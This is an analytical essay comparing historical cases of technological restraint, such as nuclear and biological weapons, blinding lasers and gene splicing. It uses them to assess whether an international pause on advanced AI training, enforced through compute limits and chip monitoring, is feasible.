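Moral objection probably mattered more in Sweden than in any other case here, because opponents of the bomb could split the governing party. Their campaign delayed a decision until practical considerations weighed against the weapons. There is also strong evidence that cost mattered. Fear of retaliation contributed too, since opponents argued that a Swedish bomb would make the country a target for Soviet nuclear weapons. Although Sweden had no formal alliance, its military planners increasingly expected the United States to help if the Soviet Union attacked. We cannot tell whether moral objections would have been enough without that expectation.

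South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. Its white minority government secretly completed six bombs while it was isolated abroad and feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed soon after becoming president in 1989. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993.

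By 1989 the danger that had justified the bombs was disappearing. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, Namibia was about to become independent and the Cold War was ending. The bombs were also making it harder to end South Africa's isolation. The evidence for these motives is strong, since de Klerk gave them himself and the timing fits. Many people suspect that his government also did not want a Black-led government to inherit the weapons, which is plausible but hard to prove. There is little evidence of a moral objection to the bombs. Saving money cannot have been the main reason, because South Africa had already paid to build them.

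### Alliances, pressure and inspection

Several of Sweden's contemporaries, including West Germany and Japan, could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of their own to deter an attack. This protection also gave the United States influence over its allies. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to abandon a nuclear weapons programme, and South Korea could not easily refuse because American troops were defending it. Sandberg concludes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have depended more on such political pressure than on law.

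The Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserved a lead, as the Baruch Plan would have done. It recognised five nuclear powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and asked all other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only after these two rivals could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The other members got help with civil nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had dangerous neighbours and less confidence in outside protection, refused to sign and built their own.

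Inspectors provide that assurance by checking that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They are most useful when a government wants to prove that it is complying. South Africa let them compare its production records with the material it had left, which helped convince other countries that it had not hidden a bomb. Inspections are less reliable when a government wants to deceive the inspectors. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but inspectors uncovered its secret weapons programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

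Physical obstacles also helped. Sandberg notes that governments could not keep the basic science secret but could restrict access to the materials, processes and components. Biological weapons are harder to control this way because the same laboratories and equipment have many peaceful uses.

### Blinding lasers and other weapons states set aside

States have occasionally banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and it came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, called it the first since 1868 to stop a weapon "of military interest" before its use on the battlefield. Sandberg reports that states have largely supported the protocol.

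Countries arguably gave up very little by banning blinding lasers. Armies already had many other ways to kill or disable soldiers, and the protocol still let them use lasers to find targets or damage enemy equipment. Sandberg adds that interest in blinding weapons seems low, and that some countries have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which may partly get around the ban.

A Chinese state-owned company was displaying a blinding laser weapon at arms fairs in 1995, and the Red Cross thought large-scale production was imminent. There is better evidence that moral objection mattered here than in the American decision on biological weapons, because the campaign against the lasers was based on the cruelty of blinding people for life. But governments would probably have resisted the campaign much harder if the weapons had been important to them. They may also have worried about their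 own soldiers, since enemies and terrorists could easily have copied a portable laser, though there is less direct evidence for this motive. Cost does not seem to have mattered much.

Maas lists other weapons that rivals set aside. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The largest explosion to date took place in 1961, and AI Impacts thinks test bans probably helped stop bombs from becoming more powerful. A simpler explanation is that armed forces no longer needed such enormous bombs as missiles became more accurate.

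Abandoning a weapon is also not always final. The United States stopped developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1960s, but in 2018 Russia announced that it was developing one. Maas thinks a few decisions to give up weapons reflected real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion, though he admits motives are hard to separate.

The table gives the strength of the evidence for each motive in the four clearest cases.

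| | Moral objection | Low usefulness | Cost | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Moderate, mainly as political pressure | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Strong, but not sufficient alone | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| South African nuclear weapons | Weak | Strong, once the threat had faded | Weak | Weak |
| Blinding lasers | Strong | Moderate to strong | Weak | Weak to moderate |

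States sometimes forgo a weapon that an enemy keeps. Sweden decided not to build nuclear weapons even though it was near a nuclear superpower, and the United States gave up biological weapons without knowing which ones the Soviet Union had. Both had substitutes, which were conventional forces and probable American help for Sweden and nuclear weapons for the United States. The superpowers had no comparable substitute for their nuclear arsenals, and they kept them through every later agreement to limit their size.

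## What the cases share and where they differ

The United States and Sweden both gave up weapons for which they had substitutes. The tables below compare those decisions with the other main cases. For weapons, "gain" means military value to the country that owns them.

| Case | Gain | Who could keep it | Who could build it | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Probably small, with a slight chance of being very large | Mostly the public | A few research centres | High |
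| Strep A vaccines | Large, if they worked | Mostly patients | Many drug companies | High |
| Solar geoengineering | Very large, but disputed | The whole world | Several large countries | High, except for small releases |
| Nuclear power | Large | Mostly the public | Many countries | Very high |
| Gene splicing | Very large | Companies, universities, patients | A growing number of laboratories | Low until published |
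| Embryo editing | Small so far | Parents and clinics | Many laboratories | Low |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Nobody in particular | Nobody yet | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | The state | Many countries | Low |
| Nuclear weapons | Large for a threatened state | The state | Perhaps thirty countries | Moderate |
| Blinding lasers | Small | The state | Several countries | Low until used |

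| Case | Stage when stopped | Who stopped it | Enforcement | Length of restraint | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Before any vaccine test | Sponsors and funders | Strong | Nine months, until ordinary trials succeeded | None known |
| Strep A vaccines | Human trials | A US regulator | Strong in the US | 27 years | None known |
| Solar geoengineering | Outdoor experiments | Scientists, campaigners, local authorities | Weak | About 50 years | A few tiny releases |
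| Nuclear power | Before or after construction | Voters, governments, regulators | Strong | 39 years in Italy | None known |
| Gene splicing | First experiments | Scientists | Weak, then loss of funding | Seven months, then looser rules | Soviet work, one American breach |
| Embryo editing | Before the first birth | Scientists, then legislators | Strong in many countries | 11 years | Three children born |
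| Mirror bacteria | Long before anyone could build one | Scientists | Weak | Two years | None known |
| Biological weapons | After development | A US president, then a treaty | Weak | 57 years in the US | A huge Soviet programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Anywhere from first studies to finished bombs | Governments, often under foreign pressure | Strong | 56 years under the treaty | Iraq's secret programme, North Korea's bombs |
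| Blinding lasers | Just before deployment | States, by treaty | Weak | 31 years | None known |

### Who could have kept the gain

Only gene splicing and nuclear weapons offered a large gain that whoever developed them could have kept. Scientists went back to gene splicing within months, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. With challenge trials, strep A vaccines, geoengineering and nuclear power, the gain to society was large or might have been, but whoever went ahead would have kept little of it. In the remaining four cases, the gain was small.

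This pattern suggests that developers' limited ability to capture the value of these technologies explains more of the cases than ethical objections do. The objections still mattered, because without them even a small gain might have been worth pursuing, but in few of these cases had they stopped developers who had a strong incentive to proceed.

The scores are judgments, and the Soviet Union is an awkward exception. American officials thought biological weapons were almost useless to a nuclear power, yet the Soviets, who also had nuclear weapons, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

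Genetically modified crops in Europe are a better counterexample, because the companies selling them expected large profits. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) describes how European opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, and how governments had in practice stopped approving new ones by 1999. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe. Yet Europe grows only one such crop today and has 0.05% of the world's total. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and has taken part in protests against AI, so his estimates of how much protesters achieved are rough. But the outcome is clear, and value capture cannot explain it. It probably helped that Europeans had plenty of ordinary food and that the companies could still sell their seeds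 elsewhere.

### Norms, scientists and warning shots

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts draws several lessons from the group's three case studies, though he says he wrote them up more confidently than he believes them. The main one is that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators can enforce them. He thinks that if Pfizer had defied the Food and Drug Administration and infected volunteers with COVID-19, the company would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived.

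That seems right, and nobody is known to have defied the rules on challenge trials or built an illegal nuclear power plant. But a large trial or a reactor is also very hard to hide, so we can't tell from these cases whether people were deterred by the norm or by the risk of being seen. Embryo editing is a better test because a small team can do it in secret. One team did, even though scientists had condemned it and many countries prohibited it. Korzekwa accepts that governments and companies will break a norm if they think they can get away with it, and gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as his best example.

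His second lesson is that small scientific communities have unusual influence over a technology in its early stages. The cases of geoengineering, gene splicing and mirror bacteria all support this. Scientists also have colleagues abroad, so their disapproval spreads to other countries more easily than, for example, Italian attitudes to nuclear power. Scientists can also use their influence to end restraint, as Paul Crutzen did when he called for research on geoengineering. Their influence weakens once companies take over. Harrison points out that universities ran both cancelled aerosol experiments, and that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than large companies with money already invested.

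Warning shots are harder to assess. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite Tuskegee. Korzekwa suggests this may be because memorable disasters changed the course of these technologies, or because opponents find them useful in arguments they would have made anyway. He cannot say how much each reason contributes.

Societies do not need a disaster to forgo a technology. Scientists paused gene splicing and advised against mirror bacteria before anyone had been hurt, and states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. Harrison thinks the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease alarmed the public about modified crops, though neither involved a modified crop. A disaster is also not always enough, since France kept its reactors after Chernobyl. Disasters seem to matter most where opponents already have a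 way to act, such as a referendum.

Korzekwa also thinks restraint lasts longer when the people who judge safety do not share in the profits. The contrast between American nuclear regulators and the scientists who relaxed their own rules on gene splicing supports him. But this separation better explains why rules last than why anyone holds back in the first place. The sponsors of COVID-19 vaccines stood to profit, yet they declined to run challenge trials before any ethics board had refused one. Separation can also keep a mistaken rule in place, as with the strep A regulation, which stayed in force for 27 years.

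Korzekwa's last lesson is that limiting the use of a technology also slows its improvement. If few people use it, it stays expensive and unfamiliar, so restraint could last even if no one kept campaigning for it. This fits geoengineering, where a lack of experiments became an argument against experiments, but it fits nuclear power less well, because American costs rose even while companies were building many reactors. Korzekwa is less sure how large the effect is for challenge trials, but expects that researchers are at least somewhat worse at running them than they would be with more practice.

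### Restrictions that failed

Any explanation of successful restraint also has to fit the restrictions that failed. Sandberg, who looked at both, concludes that bans can work in three circumstances: when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

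Recreational drugs meet none of the conditions for success. Criminals can make them in small laboratories, demand is high and supply crosses many borders. Production and use remain widespread after decades of enforcement, and chemists keep designing new drugs that existing laws do not cover. File sharing also survived prosecution around the world. Innovation in file sharing seems to have slowed only when cheap and convenient streaming arrived, so a substitute may have achieved more than the law.

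Sources disagree about how well American limits on exporting encryption worked. The United States classified encryption as a "defense article", and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the rules as having prevented its broader private development and use until 1996. Sandberg thinks the rules largely failed because people could copy algorithms and code so easily. Both may be partly right. The American government could decide for everyone only within its own territory, so it could make companies selling software abroad obey the rules but could not stop knowledge from spreading.

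Sandberg finds that research and commerce are easier to stop than the technology itself. Researchers need funding and a good reputation, and businesses avoid lawsuits, whereas drug dealers are already breaking the law. The drug laws therefore drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while people went on taking them. American limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research had a weaker effect, because private donors and individual states paid for the work instead.

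Margarine fits the pattern less well. Sandberg lists it among the less successful restrictions, but Canada's ban lasted 63 years, longer than any period of restraint in the table. Many people wanted margarine, but a single government controlled the market, and shops could hardly sell a popular food in secret. The ban is a poor example of ethical restraint because it mainly protected dairy farmers, but it does show that a government can enforce a ban for decades.

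Online gambling suggests why a single point of enforcement can make up for high demand. In 2006 the United States barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people got around the law, but it kept a market aimed at Americans from growing. The government could regulate the few businesses that handled the money instead of having to find every gambler or website.

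Sandberg's conditions fit the main cases fairly well. Nuclear power needs large, visible plants, and few people want mirror bacteria, whereas gene splicing needed no such plants and many people wanted it. But he drew his conditions partly from the same history, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers, so these cases don't test them independently. He also does not say how many conditions a ban needs. Low demand alone seems to be enough for a while, as with blinding lasers, which many states could have built.

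Visibility also requires that an inspector be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Rockets posed a similar problem. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections as part of a freeze on ballistic missiles, because Soviet missiles and space rockets used similar equipment and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s it was keeping its missiles in underground silos, which satellites could distinguish from space launch sites, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections.

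### The technologies nobody remembers

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more analysis. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, he argues that even a long list may be an underestimate. People remember weapons that were built and treaties that failed, but they tend to forget technologies that stayed on paper, and some decisions left no public record.

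He is right that such cases are easy to miss, but his list covers much more than ethical restraint. Weavers had worked for five thousand years by the time the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, and the delay was apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the end of French hovertrains to conflicts of interest among the elite. These examples are good evidence that societies do not build everything as soon as they can, but not that people will give up something valuable to protect others.

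Electric cars are a disputed example. Maas says they had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics reply that batteries were too weak to compete until recent decades, which is a simpler explanation and probably the main one. The two explanations overlap, since people associated electric cars with women partly because the cars made shorter journeys and did not need cranking by hand. But if poor batteries were the main reason, this is not a case of resisting a tempting technology, because buyers were rejecting an inferior product.

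Forgotten projects therefore cannot show how common restraint is. Some were probably valuable technologies that people gave up for good reasons, but many others must have been bad ideas. Adding both kinds to the list of cases could raise or lower the share that counts as restraint.

A more serious problem is that AI Impacts looks for cases in which restraint occurred. If researchers find 20 genuine examples, people may have resisted half of 40 comparable temptations or 1% of 2,000. The examples would look the same either way, and nobody has counted the temptations that people gave in to.

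### Doubtful precedents

Some of the longest bans in the literature may never have existed as described. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the common claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing for centuries to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Ottomans themselves adopted it in the nineteenth century, and later historians repeated it. The first Turkish-Muslim printing house did open late, in 1727, but *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* (Titleman) lists other explanations scholars have offered, including opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic. If there were few buyers, the case would fail the test of gain as well as the test of motive.

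Japan's supposed renunciation of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns is also doubtful. Maas describes it as a 250-year ban, but historians have since found that guns were common in Japanese villages, where farmers used them to protect crops from animals. The government regulated guns, and for long periods people rarely used them against each other, but Japan did not give them up. Sandberg has similar doubts about China's bans on overseas trade, whose purpose and strictness varied from one dynasty to the next.

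Pessimists rely on these stories as much as optimists do. Harrison reports that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman uses the Ottoman and Japanese cases to argue that containment always fails in the end. In *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium), the writer Kevin Kelly also lists Japanese guns among about 40 large-scale prohibitions he found in the last thousand years. He concludes that bans are "in effect postponements" and that they have become shorter as technology has sped up.

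Kelly's evidence that bans have become shorter is weak, because his chart leaves out every ban that is still in force. The ban on biological weapons, for instance, would be missing. A ban that began 30 years ago can appear on the chart only if it lasted less than 30 years, while one that began 500 years ago could have lasted for centuries. Recent bans would therefore look shorter even if the typical length of a ban had not changed.

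### A list that includes the failures

Selection bias is less of a problem in arms control, because historians have recorded the failures too. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and judge how each turned out.

| Outcome | Attempts |
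|---|---|
| Successful, or mostly so | 26 |
| Partly successful | 3 |
| Failed, or did not last | 12 |
| Unknown | 3 |

About 63% of the attempts with a known outcome were successful or mostly successful. This is much better than a pessimist would expect, but some successes were easy, such as the agreements to keep weapons off the moon and nuclear weapons off the seabed, where few states had much reason to put them. The list also counts Japanese firearms as a success, and biological weapons as a general success despite the Soviet programme. Most importantly, it includes only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Scharre and Lamberth stress that states usually compete without such limits, so 63% is not the chance that they will hold back from a new weapon.

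Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states will give it up. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but states have been far more willing to give up gas because it is less useful to them. They also find that complete bans work better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, states agreed to restrict how submarines could attack merchant ships, but the restrictions collapsed once fighting began. None of the three attempts that the list describes as regulating use clearly succeeded.

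Whether a ban is legally binding seems to matter little. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs without a treaty requiring it, while states broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War. Fear of retaliation was often a better safeguard. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a country that could retaliate with gas.

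Predictions provide another check, because people made them before knowing whether restraint would succeed. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Only nine have them today. The forecasters may have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb, but the gap is large enough to suggest that alliances, pressure and inspections made a real difference.

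### What best separates success from failure

Most of the differences between the cases are due to how much the actors able to build the technology would gain by going ahead, given the available substitutes, and how easily others could detect them doing so.

| | Easy to detect | Easy to hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Little to gain** | Nuclear power in Italy, geoengineering, challenge trials: restraint held, apart from tiny releases | Blinding lasers, embryo editing, American biological weapons: restraint mostly held |
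| **Much to gain** | Nuclear weapons: most countries held back, but nine did not | Gene splicing, encryption, drugs, file sharing: restraint was brief or failed |

The gain to the builder appears to matter more than the risk of detection. Restraint usually held when the gain was small, even if people could have worked in secret. When the gain was large, detection helped but was not always enough. European resistance to genetically modified crops shows that determined opponents can overcome a commercial incentive, at least in one region.

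With so few cases, it is easy to find a coincidental pattern. If someone scored ten cases on nine yes-or-no features by tossing a coin, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one feature matched the outcome (whether restraint held), or its opposite, in eight or more cases. Real features are also open to interpretation, and anyone scoring them already knows the outcome. A scorer might infer that demand for blinding lasers was low from the fact that states gave them up, then use low demand to explain why they did, which would be circular.

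The cases are also not independent. Paul Berg and David Baltimore helped shape the restraint on both gene splicing and embryo editing, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that arms treaties often build on earlier ones. The ten cases therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

We can still be fairly confident that the builder's gain and the ease of detection matter, because they also explain the failed restrictions and much of the record of arms control. The evidence is weaker for norms, scientific communities and warning shots, each of which helped in some cases and was absent or ineffective in others. It is weakest for ethical objection on its own, because almost every case in which objection seems to have succeeded also involved a small private gain, a good substitute or a technology that was not yet ready.

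## Whether the cases show that an AI pause is feasible

In the earlier cases, restraint usually held when those who could build the technology had little to gain from it, and it was stronger when others could easily detect violations. Whether an AI pause is feasible depends on how AI compares on both points and on what people mean by a pause.

Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, describes a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. They came closer to agreeing that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above a certain level, such as those that took more computation to train than OpenAI's GPT-4, and leave smaller ones alone.

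People often confuse three claims about an AI pause: that it is possible at all, that it could last, and that it could cover every serious developer. The halt to gene splicing in 1974 shows that researchers can pause, but it lasted only seven months. Italy has done without nuclear power for decades, while neighbouring France has kept its reactors. *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI* argues that governments could slow AI with ordinary regulation and economic measures, which have many precedents, whereas a long moratorium would need unprecedented international cooperation.

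### Whether countries are in an arms race

Grace listed slowed technologies to show that restraint is ordinary. She thinks people tend to treat any force as either zero or unlimited. They dismiss a pause if it cannot last forever, and assume that if AI is profitable, no law could outweigh the profit.

She also argues that coordination doesn't need a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it, and people avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street because others would find it odd. If AI endangers whoever builds it, good information might be enough to stop most people from building it. Even if only some people were worried, their disapproval could spread, and countries with similar interests could pass similar laws without a treaty. But eating sand and wearing Victorian clothes tempt very few people, and the comparison with sand works only for people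 who already believe that building powerful AI would probably kill them.

Grace's more useful argument compares an ordinary arms race with one in which building the technology might destroy everything both countries have. In the ordinary race, each of two countries can spend one unit on weapons, and a country that arms alone takes ten units from the other. Each therefore does better by arming, whatever its rival does. The table shows what one country gains or loses.

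| | Both build | Only this country builds | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of destruction | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain destruction | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

Each country's best choice depends on *p*, the chance of destruction. If its rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p*, so the country should hold back too if *p* is above 45%. If its rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so the country should build unless *p* is above 90%. Each country therefore does best by copying its rival when *p* is 50%, and no country should build when destruction is certain.

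Grace made up these numbers, and extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for a weapon. If it counted as a loss of 100 units, two countries that trusted each other should both hold back at any risk above about 8%. The median AI researcher in the survey she cites put the risk of extinction at 5–10%. But a country that expected its rival to build should still build at any risk below 90%, because the model assumes that a second builder adds no further risk. Fear of extinction can therefore give both countries a reason to stop together, but neither a reason to stop alone, so they would need a way to check on each other.

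Grace points out that this gives either side a chance to propose that both slow down. China could do so, for example, if only the fear that China would go ahead stops the United States from regulating AI. In a more detailed model, she finds that a country can do best by concentrating on safety even while its rival races, because the rival can use some of the safety research. She stresses that the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

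### Fifty years without a police state

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts is more concerned about whether a pause could last. Regulation stifled nuclear power in the United States while growth and innovation continued in other industries, and he thinks the same could happen to AI. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023, which he admits exaggerates slightly. That person might expect a nuclear war or an economic collapse, though neither happened.

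Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry takes place in one or a few cities. If regulation destroys such a cluster, the work does not usually move abroad, because few places have the necessary skills, money and legal system. Copying an existing technology is much easier, because the design exists and everyone can see that it works. He therefore expects governments to be better at preventing a technology's invention than its spread. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by his count only the United States and France developed them independently.

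He overstates the evidence when he says that most of it is for global pauses of about 50 years. The American nuclear industry stalled, but France and South Korea kept building reactors, and American utilities could burn coal and gas instead. Geoengineering is closer to a global pause, but most of its expected benefit is still decades away. Neither case shows that rival countries would all go 50 years without something they badly wanted.

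Critics think a lasting AI pause would need far more intrusive policing than nuclear power did. Matthew Barnett, whom Heninger quotes, accepts that ordinary institutions might manage a 50-year pause, but believes an indefinite one would probably require a worldwide police state. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. Both worry that AI research could move to countries with looser rules, and that training powerful AI could eventually become cheap enough for almost anyone to do.

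How soon that might happen depends on whether research continues during the pause. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, report that the price of computing power halves about every two and a half years. By one estimate from image recognition, better software also halves the computation needed for a given result every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000. If software stopped improving but hardware kept getting cheaper, the run would cost about $60 million and would still be a large project needing funding, staff and premises.

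Heninger expects software progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would go elsewhere. That is plausible if companies can no longer profit from the research, but much less so if some countries keep funding it. Erdil and Besiroglu also point to the human brain as evidence that intelligence in principle needs little energy or data. Monitoring every project that small would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

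The police-state objection is therefore strong against a ban meant to last centuries but weak against one meant to last ten years. Heninger also doubts that a police state would solve the problem. An institution can last 1,000 years only if each new generation is persuaded to keep it, and he thinks people are more likely to keep one they believe in than one they merely fear.

Belrose has a separate objection to shorter pauses. She expects any realistic pause to leave out some countries, and to restrict software but not chips. Chips would be 16 times better for the same price after ten years, and 256 times better after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train much more powerful models, with little time to find and correct their faults. Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the limit in small steps, but she doubts that politicians would follow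 a careful schedule. She also thinks the least cautious researchers would move to countries without a pause, or work illegally on computers abroad.

### Technologies that multiply output

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that most of the precedents apply to AI. They think AI that could widely replace human labour might increase the world's output tenfold or more, and that few if any earlier technologies had a similar effect. The closest comparisons they find are farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

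England tried to keep those machines to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s people frequently smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the bans seemed futile, and the government repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to slow the spread of its technology in any meaningful way.

The English example is better evidence against export controls than against a pause. England was using the machines itself and getting visibly richer, so foreigners knew exactly what to copy. It never tried to stop everyone, including its own manufacturers, from inventing them. The case therefore fits Heninger's view that it is harder to prevent a technology from spreading than from being invented. It is a bad sign for any attempt to contain an AI model after someone has built it.

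Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI offers both wealth and military advantage. Countries would cooperate, but imperfectly. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent "explosive growth", by which they mean world output growing by 30% a year. They accept that rules could delay AI's economic impact, and that the size of the largest training runs should make limits enforceable for some time, but they doubt that governments could hold growth to its historical rate for several decades.

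### How AI compares in late 2026

In 2023 Heninger could argue that politicians had no good reason to believe promises of enormous wealth from AI, which sounded like the hype around other technologies. Investors have since bet heavily on those promises. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The sum includes some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years. The companies are spending in the hope of earnings that may not come, but no developer in the earlier cases had nearly as much to lose from a halt. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts expected this difference, writing that AI companies would probably capture the value they create more easily than builders of nuclear plants or geoengineers would.

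AI also has far more users than any of the earlier technologies had when people restricted them. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Banning chatbots would be very unpopular, but a pause could leave them available. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes stopping the development of more capable systems while people keep using current ones. Users would then lose only future improvements.

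The small number of leading developers makes restraint easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce the strongest public models. But Chinese companies are only some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to download, so an agreement among the three American companies would gain little time unless China joined it.

Chips are the best reason for optimism that an AI pause is feasible. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them, and one American company, NVIDIA, designs most of them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are easy to see from space. However, Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear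 power plant is recognisable early in its construction.

A finished model is much easier to hide than a data centre. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, fit on an ordinary hard drive and can be copied, unlike a reactor or a stock of plutonium.

AI therefore most resembles nuclear weapons among the earlier cases. In both cases, the gain is large, the builder can keep much of it, the largest projects are visible, and the leading states are rivals. Most countries have forgone nuclear weapons, but nine have not. Korzekwa explains why a similar result might not be enough for AI. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the danger, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a pause that covered most developers would only delay the danger until one of the others succeeded.

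### A limit on training computation

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed a hard limit on the computation used to train a model. Training GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and he thought people could get nearly all the benefits they wanted without using much more. His precedents included human cloning and the editing of heritable DNA, both of which had far less money behind them than AI. Developers have since trained models with much more computation than GPT-4 took.

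Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, works out what such a limit would require and how governments could lose the chance to impose one. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement of this kind. Under the plan:

- States ban training runs above a set amount of computation.
- They move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
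- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for a banned training run.
- Inspectors track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored centres receive them.
- States restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on more efficient training.
- Each state lets its rivals verify all of this.

The plan focuses on training because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. People could keep using existing models, as long as they were not too dangerous.

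Checking compliance with a pause would be difficult. Monitoring equipment would have to distinguish AI training from ordinary use without revealing everything a company or an army does with its computers, and resist tampering by a state. Existing methods are mostly prototypes. If rivals did not trust these methods, each could demand to see everything the other ran, or both could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Verifying restrictions on research might mean keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Peter Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

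He identifies 15 developments that could end the option of restraint, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Too many existing chips to find; too many chip makers to track | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| Training limit | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need far less computation | Training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research | |
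| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI; war, or power spread among more states | Lobbying by AI companies; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

More efficient algorithms would weaken a limit on the computation used to train AI models. Estimates of how much they reduce the computation needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Suppose governments set the limit at a tenth of the computation now needed to train a dangerous model. Developers could train such a model within the limit after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The limit could therefore work for long only if restrictions on research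 worked too.

Creating a dangerous model would be even harder to undo. Developers make many copies of the weights during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the country's nuclear production records with the material it had left, but a deleted file leaves no material for inspectors to measure.

Peter Barnett admits that nobody can say exactly how many untracked chips or how much progress would be too much. He therefore recommends acting early with measures that do not themselves halt anything: locating existing chips, building location trackers into new ones, keeping chip production concentrated, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. This advice is sensible if the steps are as cheap as he believes. But uncertainty alone does not show that the window for a pause is about to close, since the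 same argument would have applied five years ago and might apply five years from now.

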